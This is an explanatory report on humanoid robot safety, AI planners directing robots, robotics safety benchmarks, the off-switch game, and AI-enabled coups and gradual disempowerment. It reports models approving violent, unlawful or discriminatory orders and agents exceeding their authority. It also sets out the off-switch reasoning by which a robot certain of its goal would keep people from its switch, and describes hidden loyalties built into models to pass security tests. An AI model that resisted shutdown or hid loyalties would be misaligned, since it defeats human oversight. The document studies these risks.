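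The injury record is even less useful for predicting injuries from humanoids, because it comes mostly from machines that stay in one place and cannot fall over. Even if no one was seriously hurt in the 65,000 hours that Agility's Digit has worked, the true rate could be as high as one serious injury per 22,000 hours. At that rate, 25,000 robots each running 4,500 hours a year would cause about 5,200 serious injuries annually. The real number may be far lower, but Digit has not worked enough hours to rule out the higher figure. Those hours also include little unsupervised work around children or visitors.

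### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the leading humanoid maker Figure, claims the company neglected these risks. He sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He says Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. His complaint says the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025). It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

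Mike Kalil's blog post *'Skull-Cracking Force'* describes more of Gruendel's allegations. Gruendel claims that in impact tests Figure 02 produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, and that the robot in the refrigerator incident narrowly missed an employee. He says staff stood near the robots without barriers or reliable emergency stops. He also says the company dropped a project to certify the emergency stop and removed another safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance. According to the complaint, Figure showed investors a detailed safety plan and cut it back after they had invested.

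The claim about force is physically plausible. If the pain threshold is the 130 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the skull, 20 times that is 2,600 newtons, and laboratory tests have broken the thinner bone at the side of the head at roughly that force. But many industrial machines can hit that hard. The more serious allegation, that Figure let people stand beside the robot without adequate protection, depends on evidence the public has not seen.

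Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gruendel says the company fired him on 2 September 2025, only weeks after giving him a raise and a positive review, citing a "change in business direction". A good review would make poor performance a less convincing explanation, but it would not prove that Figure retaliated against him or that its robots were unsafe.

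No ruling, settlement or trial date appears to be public, so the allegations remain unproven. They concern Figure 02, which the company has since retired, and they do not establish how safe Figure 03 is. If the case goes to trial, the impact tests may become public, and other engineers could check how hard the robot hit and what was supposed to stop it.

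## When a general AI model directs a robot: mistakes, harmful orders and the off switch

When a general AI model directs a robot, it usually looks at the scene and decides on the next step, while a second program moves the joints. The robot can use what the model learned from text and pictures, but it also inherits the model's mistakes. In tests, general models have misread scenes, made unsafe plans and accepted harmful orders. Engineers can limit the damage with a small, separate program that blocks dangerous movements. Theorists have also worked out when a robot would have a reason to let people switch it off.

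### From an order to a movement

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a planner of this kind. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers give it a list of tools, such as a navigation program or a movement model like π0.7. The planner calls one tool at a time, watches live video to see whether the step has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. The human coach did roughly the same when π0.7 learned to use the air fryer.

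Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a task took 100 decisions and each was right 99% of the time, the robot would get all of them right in only 37% of attempts. The planner therefore has to notice its mistakes, which is still hard. ER 2 correctly identifies which fifth of a task a robot has reached 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It is better at finding a critical moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. But its timing is off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres a second to cover about 1.5 metres.

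A robot can fail because the planner misreads the scene, chooses a bad step after reading it correctly, or accepts an order it should refuse. It can also fail because the movement model carries out a good instruction badly. To separate planning errors from movement errors, Google tested ER 2 with a real movement model, a simulated one, and a person operating the robot remotely. If the robot still fails when a skilled person operates it, the planner probably caused the failure.

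### Does skill at a desk carry over?

The control premise is that an AI which can do every remote job can also operate a machine. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this for the AI company Anthropic in *Claude plays robotics*. They connected general models, including Anthropic's Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, to simulated robots and a real four-legged Unitree Go2. In some tests the models commanded the motors directly. In others they wrote a control program, trained a new controller or supervised an existing one.

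The models mostly failed when they had to control the joints. None ever got a simulated humanoid up from the floor. Speed was one obstacle, since balancing takes about 83 commands a second and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. But slowness alone can't explain the failures, because the researchers paused the simulation while the models computed.

A robot arm fixed to a table was easier, because it can't fall over. But when the models chose each movement of the hand, the best of them, Claude Mythos Preview, completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. The researchers then gave the model a cursor it could place on the camera image to learn what object was there and how far away. On a set of ten tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32%, which suggests that its main difficulty was working out where things were.

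All the models did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a movement model trained for such tasks. But MolmoAct did even better alone, because the models kept overriding its good movements. The models were useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts at these.

These results count against the simplest form of the control premise, because models that write good software could not make a humanoid stand up. The results give some support to a weaker version, in which a general model and a trained controller together do jobs that the controller can't do alone. The models improved unevenly from one generation to the next, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

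### A bin, a glass door and unsafe successes

Some tests on the real Go2 went wrong. Berman and colleagues drew a crosshair on the camera image to help Claude Opus 4.6 steer. The model noticed a small bin ahead, stated confidently that it was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the robot. Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table behind the robot. It saw the table reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until someone stopped the robot.

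These single incidents can't establish how often models fail, but they show that a model can describe a scene fluently and still get a crucial fact wrong. A sensible written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a movement is safe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a similar problem in an agent that discussed the obstacles and then made plans that ignored them. It also mentions a test in which a leading model moved a robot's hand directly. The researchers stopped the trials on the real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

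A robot can also complete its task but do something dangerous along the way. If it puts a knife in the right drawer but swings the blade past someone's arm, a test that checks only the drawer counts this as a success. According to the same survey, one group of tabletop robot models succeeded in more than 90% of simulated attempts but did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of them. In a simulated kitchen, robots broke at least one safety rule in 38% to 56% of successful attempts. The success rates in most factory trials could hide the same problem, because they count finished parts.

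*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in IS-Bench, a set of 161 household scenarios, asking a model to think about safety first made the robots' plans safer but less likely to complete the task.

### Orders a robot should refuse

A robot can do harm by correctly carrying out a harmful order. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, gave language models instructions that no robot should follow, such as taking away a person's mobility aid or committing sexual predation. Every model they tested approved at least some dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions.

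They also looked for discrimination in a common setup where a robot has a fixed list of options and takes the one to which a language model gives the highest probability. One prompt described a manufacturing robot that had to choose low, medium or high trust in a person. The researchers changed only the description of the person and compared the probabilities.

GPT-3.5 assigned a probability above 70% to "low" when the prompt described the person as "mute" or a "gypsy". In another test, it predicted that a "gypsy" would have a dirty room but a "Romani" person would not, although the two words can refer to the same people. Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a local computer, assigned a probability of at least 70% to a Palestinian, Muslim or Middle-Eastern person being a high security risk.

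The test was artificial because it offered no option such as "can't tell" and gave the model personal details irrelevant to the job. A designer could avoid part of the problem by leaving such details out of the prompt. That is harder with a planner that uses video, because the footage can show a person's skin colour, headscarf or wheelchair. Both models are also several generations old, so the exact probabilities are a poor guide to current robots.

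In household tests, robots rarely refused hazardous tasks. SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that, with GPT-4 as the planner and detailed instructions, the most cautious of nine systems refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks. Another refused 7% and reached the dangerous result in 51%. In a different benchmark, AGENTSAFE, even models that perceived hazards well hardly ever refused.

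One reason may be that the danger often depends on the robot's surroundings rather than the wording of the order. "Pour out the water" is harmless over a plant but dangerous over a socket, so a model that has learned to refuse requests for weapons may not detect the danger. GPT-4 is old now, and newer models may well refuse more often. Outsiders are another risk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* also reviews experiments in which attackers hijacked AI-directed robots.

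### What ASIMOV measures

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models understand physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and used it to compare written sets of rules for robots. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, slightly worse than with no rules (89.7%). It scored 94.7% with a set of rules that Gemini had generated.

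*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder second version. The researchers used AI to turn American hospital reports of real injuries into 319 written scenarios and 287 short videos, which people then labelled. They also made 164 images that test whether a model respects a robot's physical limits. For example, the instructions might say that the robot can't lift more than 20 kg, and the user asks the model to point to everything the robot can lift. Pointing to anything too heavy counts as a violation.

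| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scenario (four choices) | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Recognise a highly severe risk | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
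| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within half a second in 56% of videos (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were good at identifying danger in general but much worse at identifying what a particular robot could safely do. The worst errors involved grippers, such as choosing a grasp that would let a lopsided object slip. Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which is a problem because a robot often needs a quick answer from an onboard computer.

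Pointing at an image is different from lifting an object, and a force limit in the arm could stop a robot from picking up something too heavy, but not from gripping a pan of hot oil by the wrong part of the handle. The violation rate is also easier to reduce than it appears from the table. All the models did better with more time to reason, and when Jindal and colleagues trained models on examples of such limits, they outperformed all the others.

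The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the planner's decisions while it directs a robot. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, stopping the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keeping the movement model away from tasks it can't do, and asking for help when an instruction is unclear. Hansen and Xu say that, in the developer's own comparison, ER 2 beats its predecessor and other leading models on two related tests, which cover following safety instructions and detecting people.

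Even a perfect benchmark score would not show that a robot is safe to use. *ARC* (2026), which promotes its own certification scheme, rightly points out that such a benchmark doesn't certify a whole machine or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Taken literally, that rules out most factory work. An older company page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, says that the models' ability to stop when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

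### A shield that does not trust the model

If a planner can be wrong about a bin, something else has to keep the robot from hitting it. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes layers of safety, from the model's reasoning about a task down to separate systems that avoid collisions. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), Corsi, Kim and Fox built a lower layer that software can check mathematically before the robot moves.

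The FEARL system divides the work between two networks. A large model reads the order and the camera image and reduces them to a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A tiny network combines this list with distance measurements from a laser scanner and chooses the movement, such as forward, left or right. The tiny network has only two layers of 32 units, so it is small enough to verify in this way. Nobody can yet do that for a network with billions of parameters.

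The software divides all the possible inputs to the tiny network into regions and looks for those where the network never makes a forbidden choice, such as driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. A region passes only if this holds for every list of numbers the large model could send. In the regions that fail, a program called a shield checks each movement as the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones. If the large model mistakes a reflection for a table, it can still send the robot the wrong way, but it can't make the robot hit something the scanner has detected.

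For the real robot, the certificate covered 77.1% of possible inputs, with 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of that certified region was unsafe. The robot could still be unsafe more than 0.5% of the time, because it might encounter the unsafe inputs disproportionately often.

Corsi and colleagues tested the system on a Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which had to reach a goal indoors. They report 18 runs. Their percentages are consistent with 18 runs with the shield and another 18 without it.

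| Outcome | With the shield | Without the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 11 (61.1%) | 11 (61.1%) |
| Collided | 0 | 5 (27.8%) |
| Failed without a collision | 7 | 2 |

The last row assumes that a run with a collision never counted as a success, which was the rule in their simulations. On that assumption, the shield turned collisions into harmless failures. That makes the robot safer for anyone nearby, but somebody still has to help it in about four runs out of ten.

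These 36 runs show that the shield probably works, but they are too few to show how well. If the shield made no difference and five of the runs were going to end in a collision anyway, all five would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time. But zero collisions in the 18 shielded runs would not be surprising even if the true collision rate with the shield were as high as 15%. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, the shielded robot would need about 300 runs without a collision.

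The equal success rates are weaker evidence still, because 11 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 83%. The larger simulated tests suggest that safety can reduce success. The shield removed every violation in those tests, but it cut one version's success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. The other versions lost between zero and 2.4 percentage points.

A shield can enforce only rules that its sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup too close to the edge of a table, which a distance scanner can't recognise. The scanner also couldn't detect that a robot shouldn't wheel away someone's walking frame. The shield might not even have stopped the robot that headed for the glass door, because the scanner's laser light can pass through glass. A shield for a walking robot would also need a safe fallback movement, since stopping suddenly may not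 be safe.

### The off-switch game

Shields and emergency stops work whatever the AI model computes, as long as the model can't disable them. It seems unwise to assume that it can't, because in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their software agents had exceeded their authority on computer networks. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

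The game has one robot and one person. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what the person wants. It is considering an action, and it can act at once and prevent the person from stopping it, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once gives an average of

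0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits and the person is a perfect judge, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more because the person has information the robot lacks. Nobody has to force the robot to accept the off switch, because accepting it serves the robot's goal.

Real people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, they sometimes stop a good action and sometimes allow a bad one, and waiting gives

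0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting at once as long as e is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot estimates that the action is good with probability *p*, acting gives 20p − 10 and waiting gives 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, waiting is better if

e < 1 − p

The robot should defer to the person if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. The next table shows how the advantage of waiting disappears as the robot becomes more certain.

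| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 40% |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 20% |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain about what people want gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, even if that person's judgment is perfect. If the person ever makes mistakes, the robot does better by its own estimate if it keeps them from reaching the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend designing robots that stay uncertain about what people want.

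*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to more kinds of people and points out how hard it is to get the robot's level of uncertainty right. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the person is irrational, has less reason to let the person switch it off. If it is too uncertain, it defers so often that it is hardly useful. For example, a robot that asked for approval before each of several hundred decisions would need a dedicated supervisor.

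A robot's certainty is most dangerous when the robot is wrong. Suppose an action is good only 60% of the time, but the robot estimates 100%. It acts at once and gets an average of 2, when waiting for a perfect judge would have given it 6. The model that walked into the bin was also sure of something false. Such errors mislead the judge too. A supervisor in another room who read that the bin was out of the way would probably have approved the next step.

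Another assumption in the game is that switching off is harmless. If the robot is a humanoid that falls when it loses power, stopping might lose 3 points instead of none. Waiting for a perfect judge would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8 points, which is still better than the 2 points from acting immediately. A robot that was 80% sure would gain only 1.4 points by waiting, compared with 2 if switching off were harmless.

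Today's models do not calculate expected values like these to choose their actions, so the game does not predict how they would treat an off switch. It also covers only one robot and one person, and whether people keep control of a society full of such machines depends on many other things. The game is useful as a guide to design. A robot should ask its supervisor when its own error rate is higher than the supervisor's, so it needs a reliable estimate of how often it is wrong.

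## Political power when work and force no longer need people

Governments and employers have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. That need has given ordinary people some power over both, even in places where they could not vote. Capable robots would weaken this power, and people fear three different results. AI systems that no longer needed people might turn against them. A small group might use machines that obey only its members to take over a country. Or people might gradually lose influence without anyone planning it.

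### How long AI will need human hands

If an AI system killed everyone today, it would soon stop running, because power stations need technicians, chip factories need engineers, and someone has to replace failed processors. Even an AI that had disabled its own off switch would depend on these workers.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI will become "self-sufficient", meaning that AI systems have enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing in number without human labour. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

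Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from how they see today's humanoids. Cotra suspects that poor control holds the robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI could make existing machines useful. Lee thinks their hands, durability and repair costs are also far from good enough. He points to Starship's delivery robot, a simple box on wheels that already worked well when he saw it six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

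Lee expects the world to need at least 100 million good humanoids, and perhaps a billion. IDC's estimate for the first half of 2026 suggests that makers will ship about 50,000 this year. If production doubled every year, they would have built 100 million in about ten years. The robots' lifespan makes little difference to this estimate unless it is very short. If each robot lasted only two years, reaching 100 million working robots would take less than six months longer, because most of them would be new anyway. If each one wore out after a week, it would take about 17 years. Cotra's date is therefore possible on the robot route if today's humanoids count as the start of the trend, but Lee doubts that they do.

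Knowledge could be an obstacle too. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on such work because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also finds it hard to rule out that AI systems could bypass robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines. Lee thinks that might take decades as well.

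AI could need people without needing their consent. Slave societies depended on the labour of people who had no say in how they were run. Lee can imagine an AI that makes all the important decisions and directs people through earpieces, though he hopes they would refuse. Refusal would work best if the AI needed a great many people. Cotra guesses that it now needs tens of millions. If that fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on volunteers or people it had threatened. Cotra thinks this could happen before AI can sustain itself without people, while Lee expects that work in mines and forests and on telephone poles will still require far more people. Cotra would like researchers to map how many people each step of AI production needs and track how the number falls, which would be much more useful than another forecast of when it will reach zero.

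### Coups without soldiers

Someone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep working, and any of them might refuse or warn the other side. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such cooperation, even in established democracies.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If the plot needs only 20 people and a large number of obedient machines, that chance rises to 82%. Real conspirators influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much replacing most of the participants with machines could reduce the risk of exposure.

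Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways AI could help a few people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models. Military robots running those models could then pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. A few insiders could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design until the group was strong enough to take over.

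The report recommends that AI companies write and enforce rules against such uses, inspect their models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Buying from several suppliers is perhaps the easiest of these to check. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty built into one company's robots would leave the other two-thirds to oppose them. The protection would disappear if all three companies used the same underlying model.

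A rule that robots must obey the law is hard to apply in a disputed election, because both sides claim to be the lawful government. Human soldiers face the same problem, but thousands of them decide separately, and a coup can fail because some units refuse to take part. Robots with identical software might all make the same choice, as two Waymo cars did when they hit the same truck.

### Armed robots in Ukraine, and the weapons talks

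No army can yet replace its soldiers with machines, but Ukraine has gone a long way towards replacing them in the most dangerous places. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day. They delivered supplies, evacuated people and fought. These figures come from a country at war, and they don't show how many missions succeeded.

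In late 2025, a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun reportedly defended a position for 45 days, according to Kirichenko (2026) in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Fakti.bg's *Robots dont bleed*, which relays a report in the Telegraph, adds that the operator was 25 kilometres away and that such a position usually requires three to six soldiers. But every two days the robot had to return to a crew about 4 kilometres from the front to reload and recharge. It kept people out of the line of fire but still needed them to operate and supply it, and Kirichenko concludes that drones can't replace infantry.

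Attacking with robots is harder. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the assault. Axe expects the loss to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. The account comes from Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Some of the 28 robots reportedly carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, and others were meant to blow themselves up.

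More of these weapons are coming. According to *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles*, Ukrainian units are combat-testing a robotic turret armed with two Kalashnikov rifles, and its developers went from idea to prototype in under six months. The turret is cheap and easy to mass-produce because it uses ordinary rifles.

People still operate these robots, which matters for the argument about coups because an operator can refuse to fire on a crowd and a technician can refuse to reload the gun. If one operator could direct 50 robots, though, a ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people. Software that chose its own targets would remove the operators' ability to refuse.

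International talks concentrate on autonomous weapons. Government experts have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The experts work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement, and their mandate was to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that work without human control, but no such treaty is in force.

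Even a successful agreement under this convention would do little to protect people from their own government. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but not to riots and similar disturbances. A government that used autonomous robots against demonstrators could therefore fall outside it and be bound only by human rights law and its own constitution.

### What a two-year lead is worth

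Rivalry between countries is the main reason to expect governments to build such machines anyway. Binder argues that a small country with an automated industrial base could field more firepower than a much more populous one without it. In an economy that doubles every year, he adds, a two-year head start means four times the production. If *L* is the lead and *d* the doubling time, both in years, the leader's advantage is

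advantage = 2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 1.5 years | 2.5 times |
| 3 years | 1.6 times |
| 28 years (2.5% growth) | 1.05 times |

This assumes that the rival starts from the same size and follows the same path two years later. If the rival started with twice the leader's industrial base, the leader's advantage would be only twofold. The advantage would also take time to appear, because the first doubling is slow. In Binder's model of the transition with plants running around the clock, the leader would have less than twice the rival's output when its own output had doubled, and about three times the rival's output when its own had grown eightfold.

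The rival might also grow faster. Suppose a democracy starts two years before an authoritarian rival but consumes half its output, so its economy doubles every 20 months. The rival reinvests everything and doubles every year. The democracy has a lead of 1.2 doublings when the rival starts, but the rival gains 0.4 doublings a year and catches up after three years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

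If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while the others stood still, it would produce more than all of them combined in about 1.6 years. But the others would have strong reasons to respond. They could copy the technology, refuse to sell magnets or machine tools, or attack before the gap became too wide. Nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion by a country with four times as many drones.

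Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage. This seems doubtful for the kind of growth Binder calculates, which comes from building more of the same factories. Twice as many identical factories would produce twice as many weapons, not better ones. To gain a technological lead, the larger economy would have to put its extra output into research.

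### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without a conspiracy or a rebellious AI. Economies and governments serve people reasonably well, it says, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because people have had it in every society so far.

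Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to gradually reduce people's influence. A company that keeps people in charge will be slower than one that lets AI decide, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. People could lose influence even if each decision to replace them is sensible on its own and the AI systems do exactly what their users ask.

The state could come to depend less on its people for taxes. Suppose wages make up 60% of national income and the government taxes them at 30%, raising 18% of national income. If wages then fell by 88% while national income doubled, the same tax would raise only about 1%. The government would have to get its revenue from the owners of machines or own the machines itself, and spending on workers' education and health would no longer pay for itself.

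Governments also depend on their people to serve as soldiers and police. A ruler can't safely mistreat the families his soldiers come from, and individual soldiers can disobey. AI could replace many soldiers and police and make surveillance good enough to stop a protest before it grew. Laws might also become so complicated that citizens needed AI to understand them.

People could lose political power and still live fairly comfortably. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than today and still vote, but their choices have little effect on where resources go. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy. A society could stay in relative disempowerment for a long time, so the claim that it would reach absolute disempowerment needs a separate argument.

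Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another, such as having the government share out the income from robots, only moves the problem from one to the other. Citizens would live on payments from a state they used to fund, which would give the state more power over them and leave them with less influence over it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's loss of influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue progressively and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because limits cost money and whoever evades them gains an advantage. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the loss of influence.

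*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But a society whose economy and politics were breaking down might not be able to keep building chip factories, and a long interruption would give people time to notice what they were losing.

The argument from competition is also weaker for states than for companies. A company that refuses a cheaper method can go bankrupt within a few years, but countries with inefficient governments often survive for generations. Competition would force every government to give up human officials only if it became much harsher, perhaps through the kind of industrial lead that Binder describes.

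### Are oil states a good comparison?

Binder, like Kulveit and colleagues, points to countries that depend on oil revenue. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, spend generously and pay the army well, so he needs his citizens' approval less. Binder concludes that "full automation could make every state a petrostate."

Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that comparing oil countries with others is misleading because the countries also differ in many ways unrelated to oil. They instead followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources, and in many of the tests they became more democratic.

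Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often, or five times as often when the comparison used a higher threshold for oil income. Ranjit Lall reached a similar conclusion after using a statistical method to fill in missing data.

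However, in *Does oil really curse democracy?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent (2018) studied 127 countries from 1974 to 2012, mostly after the nationalisations, and found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of four measures of democracy. In *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers developing countries, oil no longer appears harmful to democracy once the analysis accounts for the democratic institutions a country already had.

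Countries whose oil is running down provide another test of the idea. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross examined 36 countries where production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, these countries' democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests and competitive elections became more common, as the theory predicts. The scores had shown no unusual trend before the peak, which makes oil a more likely cause, though Andersen and colleagues are cautious about this. These countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

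Oil money probably helps autocrats stay in power when it goes directly to the government, but the effect looks too uneven to support Binder's claim about every state. Most of this research also examines why autocracies fail to become democratic, rather than whether an established democracy would collapse. Denmark, an oil producer, had the highest democracy score in the sample of 36.

The comparison with oil states is too mild in one respect, because they still need human soldiers, police and officials, as well as foreigners to buy their oil. A fully automated state might need none of these people, and no country has ever been in that position.

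The history of the oil companies suggests that it matters who receives the income. A government that owned the robots, or taxed two or three companies that did, would resemble an oil state after the nationalisations. If it instead had to tax millions of robot owners, it would still depend on its citizens' money, even if it no longer needed their work.

### Whether law, votes and ownership could last

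People who are not economically needed do not automatically lose their rights. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians hesitate to cut their pensions. This shows that votes can protect people after employers stop needing them. But pensioners also have allies whose work is still needed, since many have working children and most workers expect to retire one day. If nobody's work were needed, no one would have such allies.

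Institutions have also limited the damage from resource wealth. In a study of 62 developing countries, Masi et al. find that concentrated resources such as oil tend to weaken a state's ability to collect taxes, but not where institutions restrain the executive. Timor-Leste has become a stable democracy despite being one of the world's most oil-dependent countries. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll examine Guyana, which recently found a great deal of oil, and argue that countries can preserve democracy by reforming political competition rather than by keeping oil money out of politics. These cases are encouraging, but all of these states still need people to staff their armies and courts.

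Owning shares could give people income and some political weight, but only as long as somebody enforced their ownership. A ruler whose robots obeyed him alone could confiscate shares as easily as he could cancel an election. Constitutional rights therefore depend on who commands the robots and whether a court or parliament can make the robots stop.

Rules on who may command armed robots and who will own industrial ones would be easiest to win while governments still need people. Hyundai's union got its promises in 2026 because a strike could still halt the production lines. Voters, soldiers and taxpayers have similar bargaining power now.
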